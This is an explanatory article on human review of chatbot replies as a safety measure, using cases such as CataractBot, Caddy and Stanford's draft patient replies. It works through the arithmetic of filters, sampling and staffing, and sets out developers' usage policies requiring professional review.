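# Manual moderation of chatbot replies as a safety measure

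## What manual moderation of a chatbot's replies is

Manual moderation of a chatbot means that people read the replies the chatbot generates and approve, correct, withhold or remove them. The best-documented cases involve medical, legal or government advice, where one wrong answer can seriously harm the person who follows it. Reviewers are supposed to know the subject well enough to notice the chatbot's mistakes. Only some operators have published anything that helps to show whether reviewers do notice them and how much safer the service becomes.

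### How a model comes to give a dangerous answer

Chatbots of this kind run on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow others. Using the conversation so far, the program computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one and adds it to the text. It repeats this a few hundred times to produce a reply. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. Developers train the model further to adjust these probabilities, which makes harmful replies rarer and careful ones more likely but does not rule out harmful ones.

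Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. Many leaflets give the same limit, so the most likely continuation is also the correct one. If the person adds that they weigh 45 kilograms and drink every evening, the safe limit may be lower, but much less text covers that combination, and the usual number is still a very likely continuation. A model may well get this right, but a wrong answer is as calm and fluent as a correct one, so the person has little way to tell them apart. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, warns users that the chatbot's advice "might not always be right for your situation".

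Restricting a chatbot to vetted material reduces invented answers but doesn't eliminate them. CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot for cataract patients at an eye hospital in Bangalore, answers medical and logistical questions only from material the hospital has curated. In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment...*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 1,992 messages and found five invented answers. In one case, a patient typed "Reports?" and the bot, which had no access to patient records, replied that the test reports had already gone to the surgical team.

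### The path of one reply

An operator can put two checks between the model and the user. The first is an automated filter, software that scores each reply and either blocks it or flags it for a person. ChatGPT has such a filter. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated tools examine prompts, uploads and completions (the model's replies), and when they detect a problem, they usually warn the user or block the response.

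A filter can miss harmful replies that fall outside the categories it scores. In its report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI listed harassment, self-harm, violence and sexual content involving minors among the categories that its filter scores. A polite reply that gives the wrong dose of a drug fits none of these. An operator worried about bad medical advice needs a different filter or a person who knows medicine. With any filter, missing fewer harmful replies means flagging more harmless ones.

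The person is the other check. Flagged replies, or in some services all replies, wait in a review queue. The reviewer reads the question and the reply together and then does one of four things:

- **Approve**: the reply stands as the model generated it.
- **Correct**: the reviewer changes or adds to the reply, and the user gets the new version.
- **Withhold**: the user does not get the reply. If it has already gone out, the operator can only remove it or tell the user to disregard it.
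- **Escalate**: the reviewer passes the case to someone with more knowledge or more authority.

CataractBot has nearly all of this in one small system. Software sorts each incoming message as medical, logistical or small talk. The model answers in about nine seconds, and the answer is marked as unverified. The operating doctor then receives the question, the answer and the patient's demographic details, and is asked, "Is the answer accurate and complete?" If the doctor chooses "Yes", the patient is told that the answer is verified. If the doctor chooses "No", the patient is told to wait while the doctor types a correction, and the software merges it with the original answer and sends the result. A third option passes the question to a patient coordinator, who handles matters such as scheduling and insurance. If the doctor doesn't respond within three hours, the question also goes to a second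 doctor, and after six hours both receive a reminder.

Over 24 weeks the hospital's reviewers chose "Yes" 1,347 times and "No" 319 times, passed 112 questions to one another and left 131 without a response. They couldn't withhold an answer, because the patient already had it. They also didn't see the merged text before the patient did, so after a correction the patient again read generated text that no one had checked. Sachdeva and colleagues examined 60 randomly chosen corrections and found that the software had incorporated every one properly. That is a good sign, but zero failures in 60 is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 5 percent.

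### Where the person stands

How much good a reviewer can do depends a lot on when they see the reply. With approval before delivery, a person must approve each reply before it reaches the user. With checking after delivery, the user gets the reply at once and a person reviews it later. An operator can also read only a sample of delivered replies, or wait for someone to complain.

| When a person reads the reply | What this can prevent | What this can only repair |
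|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | The user seeing a bad reply, if the reviewer recognises it | Bad replies that the reviewer passed by mistake |
| After delivery, every reply | The user acting on a bad reply, if the correction arrives in time | Anything the user did before the correction came |
| After delivery, on a sample | The same fault recurring, once the operator has fixed its cause | Harm from the bad replies in the sample; the rest stay unknown |
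| Only after a complaint | The same fault recurring, once the operator has fixed its cause | Harm to the person who complained; errors that nobody noticed stay unknown |

The bottom row has a particular weakness with advice, because people can only complain about errors they notice. The patient who read that the surgical team already had the reports had no reason to complain.

Approval before delivery is slower, though it looks strictly better in the table. A patient who would have had an answer in nine seconds may wait hours for a doctor to become free. CataractBot's designers chose to send unverified answers so that patients would get them sooner. For ChatGPT, OpenAI uses people mainly in the ways listed in the table's lower rows. A trained team, with automated help, looks at chats that users report, and human raters periodically check how accurate the automated systems are.

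### Three things it is easily confused with

People also read chatbot replies to train models. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. One aim was to make the chatbot less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter and agree. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. This work differs from moderation, although both involve a person reading and judging a reply. The contractors do not see usernames, and their judgements change what a later version of the model will tell other people, not the bad reply that the original user received.

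A correction can repair one patient's answer and also improve the answers that other patients get later. At the Bangalore hospital, for example, a senior surgeon selects some of the doctors' verified answers and adds them to the bot's material.

Moderation of users' posts is older and more familiar than moderation of chatbot replies. According to a University of Chicago account of research by Lan Gao and colleagues, moderating a message board means checking what people upload, while moderating a generative tool means checking both the user's instructions and the tool's output. The researchers studied the policies of 14 such tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about them. Users complained, among other things, that identical requests were sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked. Reporting also differs, because any of a forum post's many readers can report it, whereas a reply in a private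 chat normally has only one reader, the person it may have misled.

Readers of companies' transparency reports can easily miss this distinction. OpenAI's EU report for 2024 deals mostly with content that users provide. If software finds suspected child abuse material in an upload, for instance, the company removes the file temporarily and a human moderator decides whether to make the removal permanent. This is serious manual moderation, but it doesn't check ChatGPT's replies for errors such as a wrong dose.

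Developers may also advise users to check a chatbot's answers themselves. OpenAI, for example, tells ChatGPT's users to consult a qualified expert before making important decisions about health, law or money. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* treats such disclaimers as a way to shift liability from the developer to the user. In that article, Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen argued that people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer". That may be true, but this safety measure relies on users to find errors in answers to questions they knew too little to answer themselves.

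### What developers require of those who build on their models

Many chatbots belong to hospitals, firms or public bodies that rent a model from a developer, and for years developers' conditions have included professional review. Under Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), a business giving consumers legal, medical or financial advice had to have the content "reviewed by a qualified professional in that field prior to dissemination". Sachdeva and colleagues (2024) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibited tailored medical advice without a qualified professional's review, and gave compliance with this rule as one reason for the platform on which CataractBot runs.

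OpenAI reworded its rule in October 2025, and some people read the new wording as a ban on medical and legal answers. According to CTV News, the company replied that "this is not a new change to our terms" and that ChatGPT would continue to help people understand health and legal information.

Newer versions of both companies' rules took effect in November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit building or offering AI tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The sensitive areas include medicine, law and essential government services.

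Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on November 12 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation, "with the authority to change or modify it", before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, plus a licence where the law requires one for the underlying activity. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy of what is sent, and the recipient must be told that AI was involved. Medical recommendations include diagnosing a condition, changing a dose and interpreting someone's symptoms or test results.

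Anthropic exempts general information, such as how a treatment works, as long as nobody applies it to the individual's circumstances. In the two paracetamol questions above, the standard maximum dose for adults is therefore general information, while the limit for a particular person who weighs little and drinks every evening is a medical recommendation.

The two rules would permit different services. OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement". A doctor who approves every reply would surely satisfy it, and a doctor who helped write the chatbot's source material and reads a sample of replies each month arguably would too. Anthropic's rule requires approval before delivery. CataractBot gives the patient an answer before any doctor sees it, which would be hard to reconcile with that rule when the answer concerns the patient's own treatment.

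OpenAI's licensing rule also covers only tools that people offer to others, so it doesn't require a clinician's involvement when someone asks ChatGPT about their own symptoms. Neither policy describes how the company would find out whether reviewers actually read the replies, which matters because even conscientious reviewers miss errors.

### Human review at OpenAI, from 2022 to now

Until October 2022, OpenAI had people review whole applications, and developers had to wait for approval. In November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, the company also dropped its registration requirement. It wrote in its changelog that it would instead monitor for violations by "a combination of automated and manual methods".

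In December 2022, *Breakthrough AI tools still rely on old-school moderation techniques* (Albergotti, 2022) reported that OpenAI was using both internal and external people to monitor content on ChatGPT and its image generator DALL-E. Generative models were poor moderators at the time. Kevin Guo, head of the moderation firm Hive, had tested one and found older software several times more accurate. He also estimated that moderating with generative AI would cost roughly 100 times Hive's price of 25 cents per thousand items.

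OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, among the tools that now flag conversations. Trained reviewers still then read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, because a message that looks harmless alone may look different in context. They dismiss the case, escalate it or find a violation, which can lead to a ban. If they see an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police.

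In these cases the reviewers are judging the user. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists enforcement actions including warnings, account restrictions and limits on sharing, but none that sends anyone a corrected answer. ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, therefore has a substantial human review operation that is mostly not manual moderation of replies. It would be a mistake to count its reviewers as a check on the quality of its medical advice.

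There is also little public evidence of how well the operation works. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), but gave no breakdown by outcome. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. In the narrative part of its EU report for 2024, the section on accuracy and possible error gives a figure for how much its filter improved but none for its reviewers' mistakes. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* adds only that human oversight supplements the automated systems. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that faces millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

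## Deciding which replies a person must see

Few operators can afford to have a person read every reply their chatbot generates. They can instead have people read only the replies a filter flags, a random sample, or a mixture of the two. Which mixture makes sense depends mostly on the prevalence of bad replies (their share of all replies), the filter's catch rate (the share of bad replies it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of acceptable replies it flags). Only the false-alarm rate is easy to learn, because reviewers can count the false alarms in their queue.

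### What speaks for each choice

Reading every reply is the only way to ensure that a person sees all the bad ones, and a small service can manage it. The staff behind CataractBot, a chatbot at an eye hospital in Bangalore, had about eleven questions a day to check. If a service gives few answers but a wrong one could be dangerous, as with chemotherapy doses, it has little reason to check only some of them.

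A filter lets a bigger service focus its reviewers on the replies most likely to be bad. But nobody reads the replies it doesn't flag, so an operator who looks only at the review queue can see reviewers stop hundreds of harmful replies a week without knowing how many others reached users.

Reviewing a random sample of replies catches few bad ones, so it directly protects few users. But because every reply is equally likely to be selected, reviewers can estimate how common bad replies are, including the kinds that nobody thought to build a filter for.

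Operators can also select replies by subject, for example by sending a pharmacist every reply that mentions a dose. This suits harms that are easy to locate but hard to score. Human investigators can also search for a known problem, and in its EU report for 2024, OpenAI described searches of this kind for activity such as fraud.

User reports cost the operator the least, but they work only if somebody reads them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, set up an account for a simulated 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT content through OpenAI's form for EU users. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, only one of the 20 reports got a response.

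### A service with 100,000 replies a day

Suppose a service sends 100,000 replies a day and 0.5 percent of them, or 500, are harmful. Its filter catches 90 percent of the harmful replies, or 450, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 99,500 acceptable ones, or 4,975. The review queue then holds 5,425 replies, and only 8.3 percent of them are harmful.

The harmful share of the queue is *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the prevalence of harmful replies, *c* is the filter's catch rate and *f* is its false-alarm rate. When *p* is small, the second term in the bracket is much larger than the first, because the filter has so many acceptable replies to flag by mistake. The resulting share surprises people who expect a filter with a 90 percent catch rate to be right about most of the replies it flags.

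A reviewer who spends two minutes on each reply and reads for six hours of a shift can check 180 replies a day. At that rate, the queue needs 31 reviewers on shift every day, and reading every reply needs 556. If each reviewer works five days a week, the operator has to employ 43 people for the queue or 778 to read everything, not counting cover for holidays.

| What people read | Replies a day | Harmful ones among them | Reviewers on shift | Harmful replies nobody reads |
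|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100,000 | 500 | 556 | 0 |
| Flagged replies | 5,425 | 450 | 31 | 50 |
| A random sample of the same size | 5,425 | about 27 | 31 | about 473 |
| Flagged replies and 500 random unflagged ones | 5,925 | 450, plus one about every four days | 33 | about 50 |

For the same amount of work, the filter finds nearly 17 times as many harmful replies as the random sample. It leaves 50 harmful replies a day unread, so the residual rate (the share of harmful replies that reach users) is at least 10 percent. The true rate is higher because reviewers also overlook some harmful replies in the queue.

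The two extra reviewers in the last row provide the operator's only direct evidence of what the filter misses, though they will find only about eight harmful replies a month. Without that evidence, the 90 percent catch rate is based only on the filter's testing. Eight is still a small number to estimate anything from, and deciding whether to open a service requires much larger samples.

### Moving the threshold, and the prevalence

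A filter gives each reply a score, and the operator decides how high the score must be before a person reviews the reply. Lowering this threshold raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The table below shows results for a stricter and a looser setting, using assumed but plausible rates, and then for the original filter with the prevalence changed.

| Case | Replies flagged | Harmful share of queue | Reviewers on shift | Harmful replies nobody reads |
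|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.5% harmful, 90% caught, 5% false alarms | 5,425 | 8.3% | 31 | 50 |
| Lower threshold: 98% caught, 20% false alarms | 20,390 | 2.4% | 114 | 10 |
| Higher threshold: 70% caught, 1% false alarms | 1,345 | 26.0% | 8 | 150 |
| Original filter, 0.1% harmful | 5,085 | 1.8% | 29 | 10 |
| Original filter, 5% harmful | 9,250 | 48.6% | 52 | 500 |

Lowering the threshold shows reviewers 40 more harmful replies, but they have to read 14,965 more replies to find them. Reviewers find a harmful reply every 24 minutes on average in the original queue, while each of the extra 40 takes about twelve and a half hours. If the harm is a lethal dose, that is well worth the time. If it is a rude remark, the operator should probably spend the money on something else, such as a better filter. Halving the false-alarm rate while catching the same share of harmful replies as the original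 threshold would cut the staff from 31 to 17.

If a better model makes harmful replies five times rarer, the operator needs only two fewer reviewers, because nearly all the work is checking false alarms. Only one in 57 of the replies they read is then harmful, which makes it harder to stay attentive. If prevalence instead rises to 5 percent, 500 harmful replies a day go unread, even though the filter is as good as before. A catch rate therefore gives little indication of how many people receive harmful replies unless the operator also reports the prevalence.

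### The same sum for ChatGPT

ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed this figure. The total is almost certainly higher now. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) put the number of users at more than 1 billion, up from about 700 million a week in mid-2025, and its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first.

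Even using the old figure, with one reply per message and the rates from the worked example, the filter would flag 136 million replies a day. Reading those would take about 753,000 reviewers on shift, compared with 13.9 million to read every reply. Even if reviewers read every flagged reply, about 1.25 million harmful replies a day would go unread because the filter misses them. The example assumes that 0.5 percent of replies are harmful. That rate was not measured on ChatGPT, but a much lower one would not change the staffing much, since the false alarms would remain.

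Manual review would be impractical even if it covered only health-related replies. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 5 percent of ChatGPT messages concern healthcare. Five percent of 2.5 billion is 125 million a day, and reading all the replies would take nearly 700,000 clinicians. The report also refers to "billions" of healthcare messages a week, while 125 million a day comes to only 875 million a week, so the real load may be heavier. The clinicians would also have to work outside normal clinic hours, when seven in ten health conversations take place.

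Random sampling, by contrast, scales well because its precision depends almost entirely on how many replies people read, not on how many the service sends. If 0.5 percent of replies are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 50 harmful ones, giving a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.64 percent. The interval is about the same whether the service sends 100,000 replies a day or 2.5 billion, and 56 reviewers can read the sample in a single shift.

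Such a sample will usually miss rare failures. A fault that appears once in 100,000 replies would turn up in a daily sample of 10,000 about one day in ten, but on a service of ChatGPT's size it would reach 25,000 users a day. A mass-market operator can therefore use human reviewers to learn how often its chatbot goes wrong, but not to stop most of the bad replies.

### How common harmful medical advice is

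There is evidence that the prevalence of harmful replies is far above 0.5 percent for medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system.

The researchers drew the cases from 4,356 real electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. Three physicians picked 149 candidates that had enough detail and clinical significance, and rewrote them so that nobody could recognise the patients. Specialists then approved ten cases in each of ten fields, from allergy to pulmonology. For each of these 100 cases, they chose ten changes that should not affect the right advice, such as an extra item of medical history. This added 1,000 variants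 to test whether a model's answers stay stable.

To grade the answers, the researchers first listed the options a model might recommend. They had eight models propose good and bad options for every case, then merged the duplicates, which left 4,249 options. Three board-certified physicians rated each option from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. Failing to recommend an option rated 7 or more counted as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counted as an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians put it at that level.

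More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. The models left out a test, a treatment or a follow-up that the patient needed, rather than recommending something dangerous. Omissions are hard for both filters and reviewers to catch, because every sentence in the reply can be correct and they have to know what it should have included.

If 24.6 percent of a service's replies really were harmful, the filter in the worked example would flag 25,910 of its 100,000 daily replies. Of those flagged, 85 percent would be harmful, but the filter would still miss 2,460 harmful replies. The operator should then stop adjusting the threshold and either read every reply or close the service.

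Everyday questions differ from these cases, though. *First, do NOHARM* describes its cases as low in urgency but perplexing, since a doctor had already seen the patient and wanted help. Most people who ask a chatbot about paracetamol want the dose printed on the box. The marking was also strict, as the software that compared answers with the list often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A "do nothing" control, which recommended no action, had more potential for harm than any of the language models tested.

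Other differences could make the figure too low. The researchers added clarifying details to the cases so that the models had enough information, but a worried person at home may not know which symptom to mention. The University of Oxford described a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people tried to identify conditions and choose a course of action from scenarios written by doctors. Its researchers warned against relying on standardised tests alone. So 24.6 percent is a poor estimate for everyday questions and not a safe upper limit.

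The definition of a bad reply matters at least as much as the choice of cases. At the Bangalore hospital, invented answers made up 0.25 percent of the messages studied, but when reviewers judged whether the same chatbot's answers were both accurate and complete, they said no 19 percent of the time. An operator has to decide which figure it wants to reduce before it can choose a filter or hire anyone.

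### Sending the uncertain cases to a person

If the wrong replies were also the uncertain ones, an operator could send only those to people. One measure of uncertainty is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it picked. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing among at each step, so if every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. A related measure, entropy, is high when many tokens were plausible at a given point and low when one token had nearly all the probability.

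*Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (Sachan, Miller and Nguyen, 2025) builds a review process on these scores and tests it on older models making financial decisions. Before launch, experts judge a sample with many uncertain outputs and a much smaller share of confident ones. After launch, the system accepts outputs above a certainty threshold and forwards the others to an expert. The first sample includes confident outputs because the experts would otherwise never see a confident mistake.

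Confident mistakes are common enough to limit this approach. Sachan and colleagues concede that perplexity and entropy do not measure whether a statement is true. The person in the earlier example weighs 45 kilograms, drinks every evening and asks for a paracetamol limit. If the model mistakenly gives 95 percent of the probability to the standard adult number, both scores are low and no person sees the reply. A correct answer may also go to an expert because its wording is unusual.

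Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and have a person review the reply when the answers differ in substance. This catches details that the model makes up differently each time, but it misses errors that the model repeats, as it might with the paracetamol limit.

Asking the model to state its confidence in each reply is an even simpler way to choose which ones to review, but the model generates "95 percent" in the same way as the rest of the reply, and nothing ensures that the number matches how often such replies are right. Suppose 400 of the 500 harmful replies in the worked example come with a stated confidence of 95 percent. A rule that sends everything below 90 percent to a person then catches at most 20 percent of the harmful replies, no matter how many reviewers the operator hires. Omissions make this worse, because high confidence in everything a reply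 says can be justified even when the reply leaves out the advice to go to hospital. An operator who wants to use stated confidence should at least compare it with experts' verdicts on a random sample first.

Many teams use a second model as a judge. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 teams that run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) and a survey of many more. Every interviewed team that used a judge model also used human reviewers. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts check the low-scoring responses and a random share of the high-scoring ones. Of the survey respondents who described how they evaluate deployed systems, 74 percent relied on people and 52 percent on models, and some used both. Only 31 answered that question, and about half of the deployed systems served a firm's own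 employees, so the figures are weak evidence about public chatbots. Combining scoring with random checks is still sound, for the same reason that the 500 unflagged replies were worth reading.

A judge's accuracy depends on what it can compare the reply with. The software that marked answers in *First, do NOHARM* was a chain of language models, and it agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with each other (0.804 against 0.784, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But it had a list of rated options for every case, which specialists had spent many hours preparing. No such list exists for a question a patient has just typed. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) instead uses a panel of models to score medical replies against general principles of harm, on the ground that physicians' annotation does not scale. That may be the only practical way to score live replies for medical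 harm, though it gives up the case-specific ratings that made the other marker trustworthy.

Automated review is probably weakest when a chatbot's underlying model checks its own replies. In *First, do NOHARM*, teams of models from different developers that reviewed one another's medical advice did better than models that reviewed their own, presumably because models from different developers make different mistakes. The improvement also depended on the final reviewer being a strong model.

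A person can also be asked to judge part of a reply instead of the whole. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) tested how to choose those parts, using reviews of scientific papers. They split each review into ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of the evidence, and had a model score each one. They calculated the value of asking a human about an aspect by multiplying how much human scores vary in ways the model's score doesn't explain by how strongly that leftover variation predicts the final verdict. A human reviewer is therefore needed when a model gives nearly the same score to everything while experts disagree widely about the papers, but not when it always scores half a point too high, which a fixed correction can solve.

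On up to 3,408 conference submissions, asking about three well-chosen aspects predicted the final score about as well as asking about all ten. Rules that picked the most important aspects, or the ones where model and human differed most, did substantially worse. A model had extracted the human scores from existing reviews, and Tan and colleagues expect real use to go less well. Nobody has shown that the result carries over to chatbots. If it does, a doctor might check only the dose and the urgency of a reply, which could take considerably less than the two minutes in the worked example.

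### What more reading costs users and reviewers

Anyone who reviews a chatbot's replies is also reading parts of users' private conversations. An early example is AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on an OpenAI model. In April 2021 its maker, Latitude, introduced a filter for sexual content involving children, and staff read the private stories it flagged. The filter also flagged innocent phrases such as "eight-year-old laptop". Players were furious about the false alarms and about strangers reading stories they had thought were private.

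In the worked example, about 92 percent of the flagged replies are acceptable, so reviewers spend most of the day in conversations where nothing went wrong. They often need to read the surrounding messages to judge a reply, which exposes more of the conversation. Lowering the threshold nearly quadruples the number of conversations they open. With a random sample of 1,000 replies, reviewers see only 1 percent of the day's replies, which is another reason to sample when the aim is to measure rather than intervene.

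OpenAI says its human review of activity on its services is in line with its privacy policy, so ChatGPT's users have accepted some human review, whether or not they noticed. OpenAI hides usernames from the contractors who rate conversations for training, but this protects users less than it seems to, because people type their names, illnesses and employers into the chat. Others may also seek access to stored conversations. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for user content in the first half of 2026.

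Operators who build on another company's model also have to consider how that company uses their data. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69 percent of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. Interviewed teams used contracts that forbid the model's developer to train on it. Such a contract doesn't cover which of the operator's own reviewers may open a patient's conversation, so the operator has to decide that separately.

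The work is also hard on reviewers. In 2021 and 2022, workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for a filter that OpenAI was building, and four of them later told TIME magazine that the job had scarred them mentally. Such material still turns up, and OpenAI made 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house for them in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. Medical review is less gruesome but still wearing, and *First, do NOHARM* calls continuous case-by-case oversight "neither scalable nor cognitively sustainable".

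A filter makes reviewing more efficient but also more unpleasant. In the worked example, a reviewer who reads everything sees about one harmful reply per shift, while one who reads the filter's queue sees 15. That is a good use of a pharmacist's time if the harm is a wrong dose, but if the harmful replies describe child abuse, the reviewer reads 15 of them a day for as long as they stay in the job. Mixing in the 500 random unflagged replies would only reduce the number to 14.

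## Approving each reply before it is sent

An operator that approves every reply before sending it doesn't have to choose which ones to read, but it needs enough reviewers to keep up. This approach has been used for an advice tool at a British charity, for draft replies to patients at several hospitals, and in a short trial on a peer-support app. In each case the model writes for a person who is answering someone else, so the recipient never talks to the model directly. Approval was probably practical only because that person was already there to do it.

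### Caddy, where a supervisor checks the draft

Citizens Advice is a network of about 250 local charities in England and Wales that give free advice on benefits, debt, housing and similar problems. Trainee advisers often have to ask a supervisor, and experienced supervisors are scarce. A branch in Greater Manchester built Caddy to draft answers to the advisers' questions. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a British government team, then helped to make it usable elsewhere. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the procedure:

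1. A client brings a problem that the adviser can't solve alone.
2. The adviser types a question to Caddy in the office's usual chat program.
3. Caddy searches the government's website and Citizens Advice's own reference material, then drafts an answer with links.
4. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any missing context and presses thumbs up or thumbs down.
5. If the supervisor approves, the adviser gets the answer with the added context and explains it to the client.

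After a thumbs down, the adviser never sees the draft. According to i.AI's *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees the supervisor's comments instead.

The adviser is a weak second check on the answer, because an adviser who could reliably spot a mistake in it would not have needed to ask. But the adviser has talked to the client and may notice that the answer rests on a false assumption, such as that the client lives alone. The supervisor knows the rules better but knows the client's situation only from the question the adviser typed.

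At a session for Scottish charities, reported in SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), someone asked whether the supervisor's review was an unnecessary step and whether staff training would be a better use of resources. Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice called the review "a crucial safeguard", especially where accuracy matters most. His argument that Caddy is compatible with the charity's accreditation to give immigration advice also depends on the review. He said that Caddy doesn't advise anyone directly and that a supervisor at an accredited organisation validates each answer.

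i.AI tested the tool in a randomised trial, which compares advisers who have it with a control group who don't. Its summary page, *Caddy*, reports that 80 percent of responses were good enough to pass to advisers without revision. An approved answer came back in about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem.

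The last result is weaker than it sounds. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that advisers were more likely to say they could resolve the problem, but nobody seems to have checked with the clients. "Twice as likely" could also mean a rise from 10 to 20 percent or from 45 to 90. Advisers' confidence is a poor measure of safety too, because they would also feel more confident in a wrong answer if a supervisor had approved it.

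UKAuthority gives the sample as over 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, but doesn't give the number of advisers or the size of the control group. The number of advisers matters because one adviser's calls resemble each other, so a thousand calls from 20 advisers provide much weaker evidence about confidence than a thousand from 500. i.AI's list of publications, *Insights*, includes full evaluations of two of its other tools, Consult and Extract, but only a blog post about Caddy.

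*i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) also reports that people in control groups have borrowed colleagues' laptops to use a tool under test, though it doesn't name the trial. If this happened with Caddy, the true benefit would be larger than the reported one, because some of the control group would have used Caddy too.

The reported speed is easier to believe. Approving replies before they are sent usually slows a service down, but here it replaced a slower conversation with the same supervisor, who had to work out each answer and type it. Stanford Law School puts the earlier response time at ten minutes.

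### Why a pass rate is not an accuracy rate

Stanford Law School's account treats the 80 percent as accuracy and says that Caddy "provided correct answers 8 out of 10 times". What the trial measured was how often supervisors approved, which depends on the supervisors as well as the drafts. Let *q* be the share of drafts that are correct, *s* the share of correct drafts that supervisors pass, and *c* the supervisors' catch rate, meaning the share of wrong drafts they stop. Then the pass rate is *qs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*). Very different services can all arrive at 80 percent:

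| Correct drafts | Correct drafts passed | Wrong drafts stopped | Pass rate | Approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| 90% | 88% | 92% | 80% | 1% |
| 70% | 95% | 55% | 80% | 17% |

These rates are invented, but the trial's published results don't rule out any row. In the last row, about one in six approved answers is wrong, and the operator's dashboard looks the same as in the first row. A supervisor who approved everything without reading it would have a pass rate of 100 percent.

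The pass rate can also understate the quality of the drafts, as in the second row. Supervisors may reject a correct draft because it is badly worded or answers a slightly different question. Vague questions from advisers were one reason for poor drafts in the pilot. To separate these possibilities, experts who don't know the supervisors' decisions would have to judge a sample of both approved and rejected drafts.

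This distinction matters for Caddy because Citizens Advice planned to automate "consistently correct responses", as Pearson told SCVO's audience. Stanford Law School describes a planned bank of "100% accurate" answers for use without a supervisor, perhaps eventually in a chatbot for the public. If an answer is judged correct because supervisors kept approving it, an error that they regularly miss will qualify for the bank and will then be sent out without anyone checking it.

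Some advisers in the pilot also wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves instead of waiting. The original principles required a supervisor to review every response, but i.AI's more recent *Building better frontline services* describes a tool that "routes responses for human checks when needed". It doesn't explain what triggers a check. Over 40 offices now use Caddy and more than 70 are waiting for it. The same page reports a 90 percent approval rating, but this one measures how much advisers like the tool.

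### Hospital replies, where the reviewer is also the sender

Many hospitals let patients message their doctors through an online portal, and clinicians have trouble keeping up. Some hospitals now have a model draft the replies. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked at Stanford in the summer of 2023. One model sorted messages into general questions, test results, medications and paperwork. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrote a draft from the message, parts of the patient's record and the last clinic note. The clinician saw the message and the draft together and clicked either "start with draft" or "start blank reply".

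Over five weeks, when a draft was available, 162 clinicians started with it 20 percent of the time on average. This average counts each clinician equally, no matter how many replies they sent. Of the 9,621 replies that had a draft available, only about 14 percent were started from it. Primary care pharmacists used drafts most, at 44 percent, and primary care nurses least, at 11 percent.

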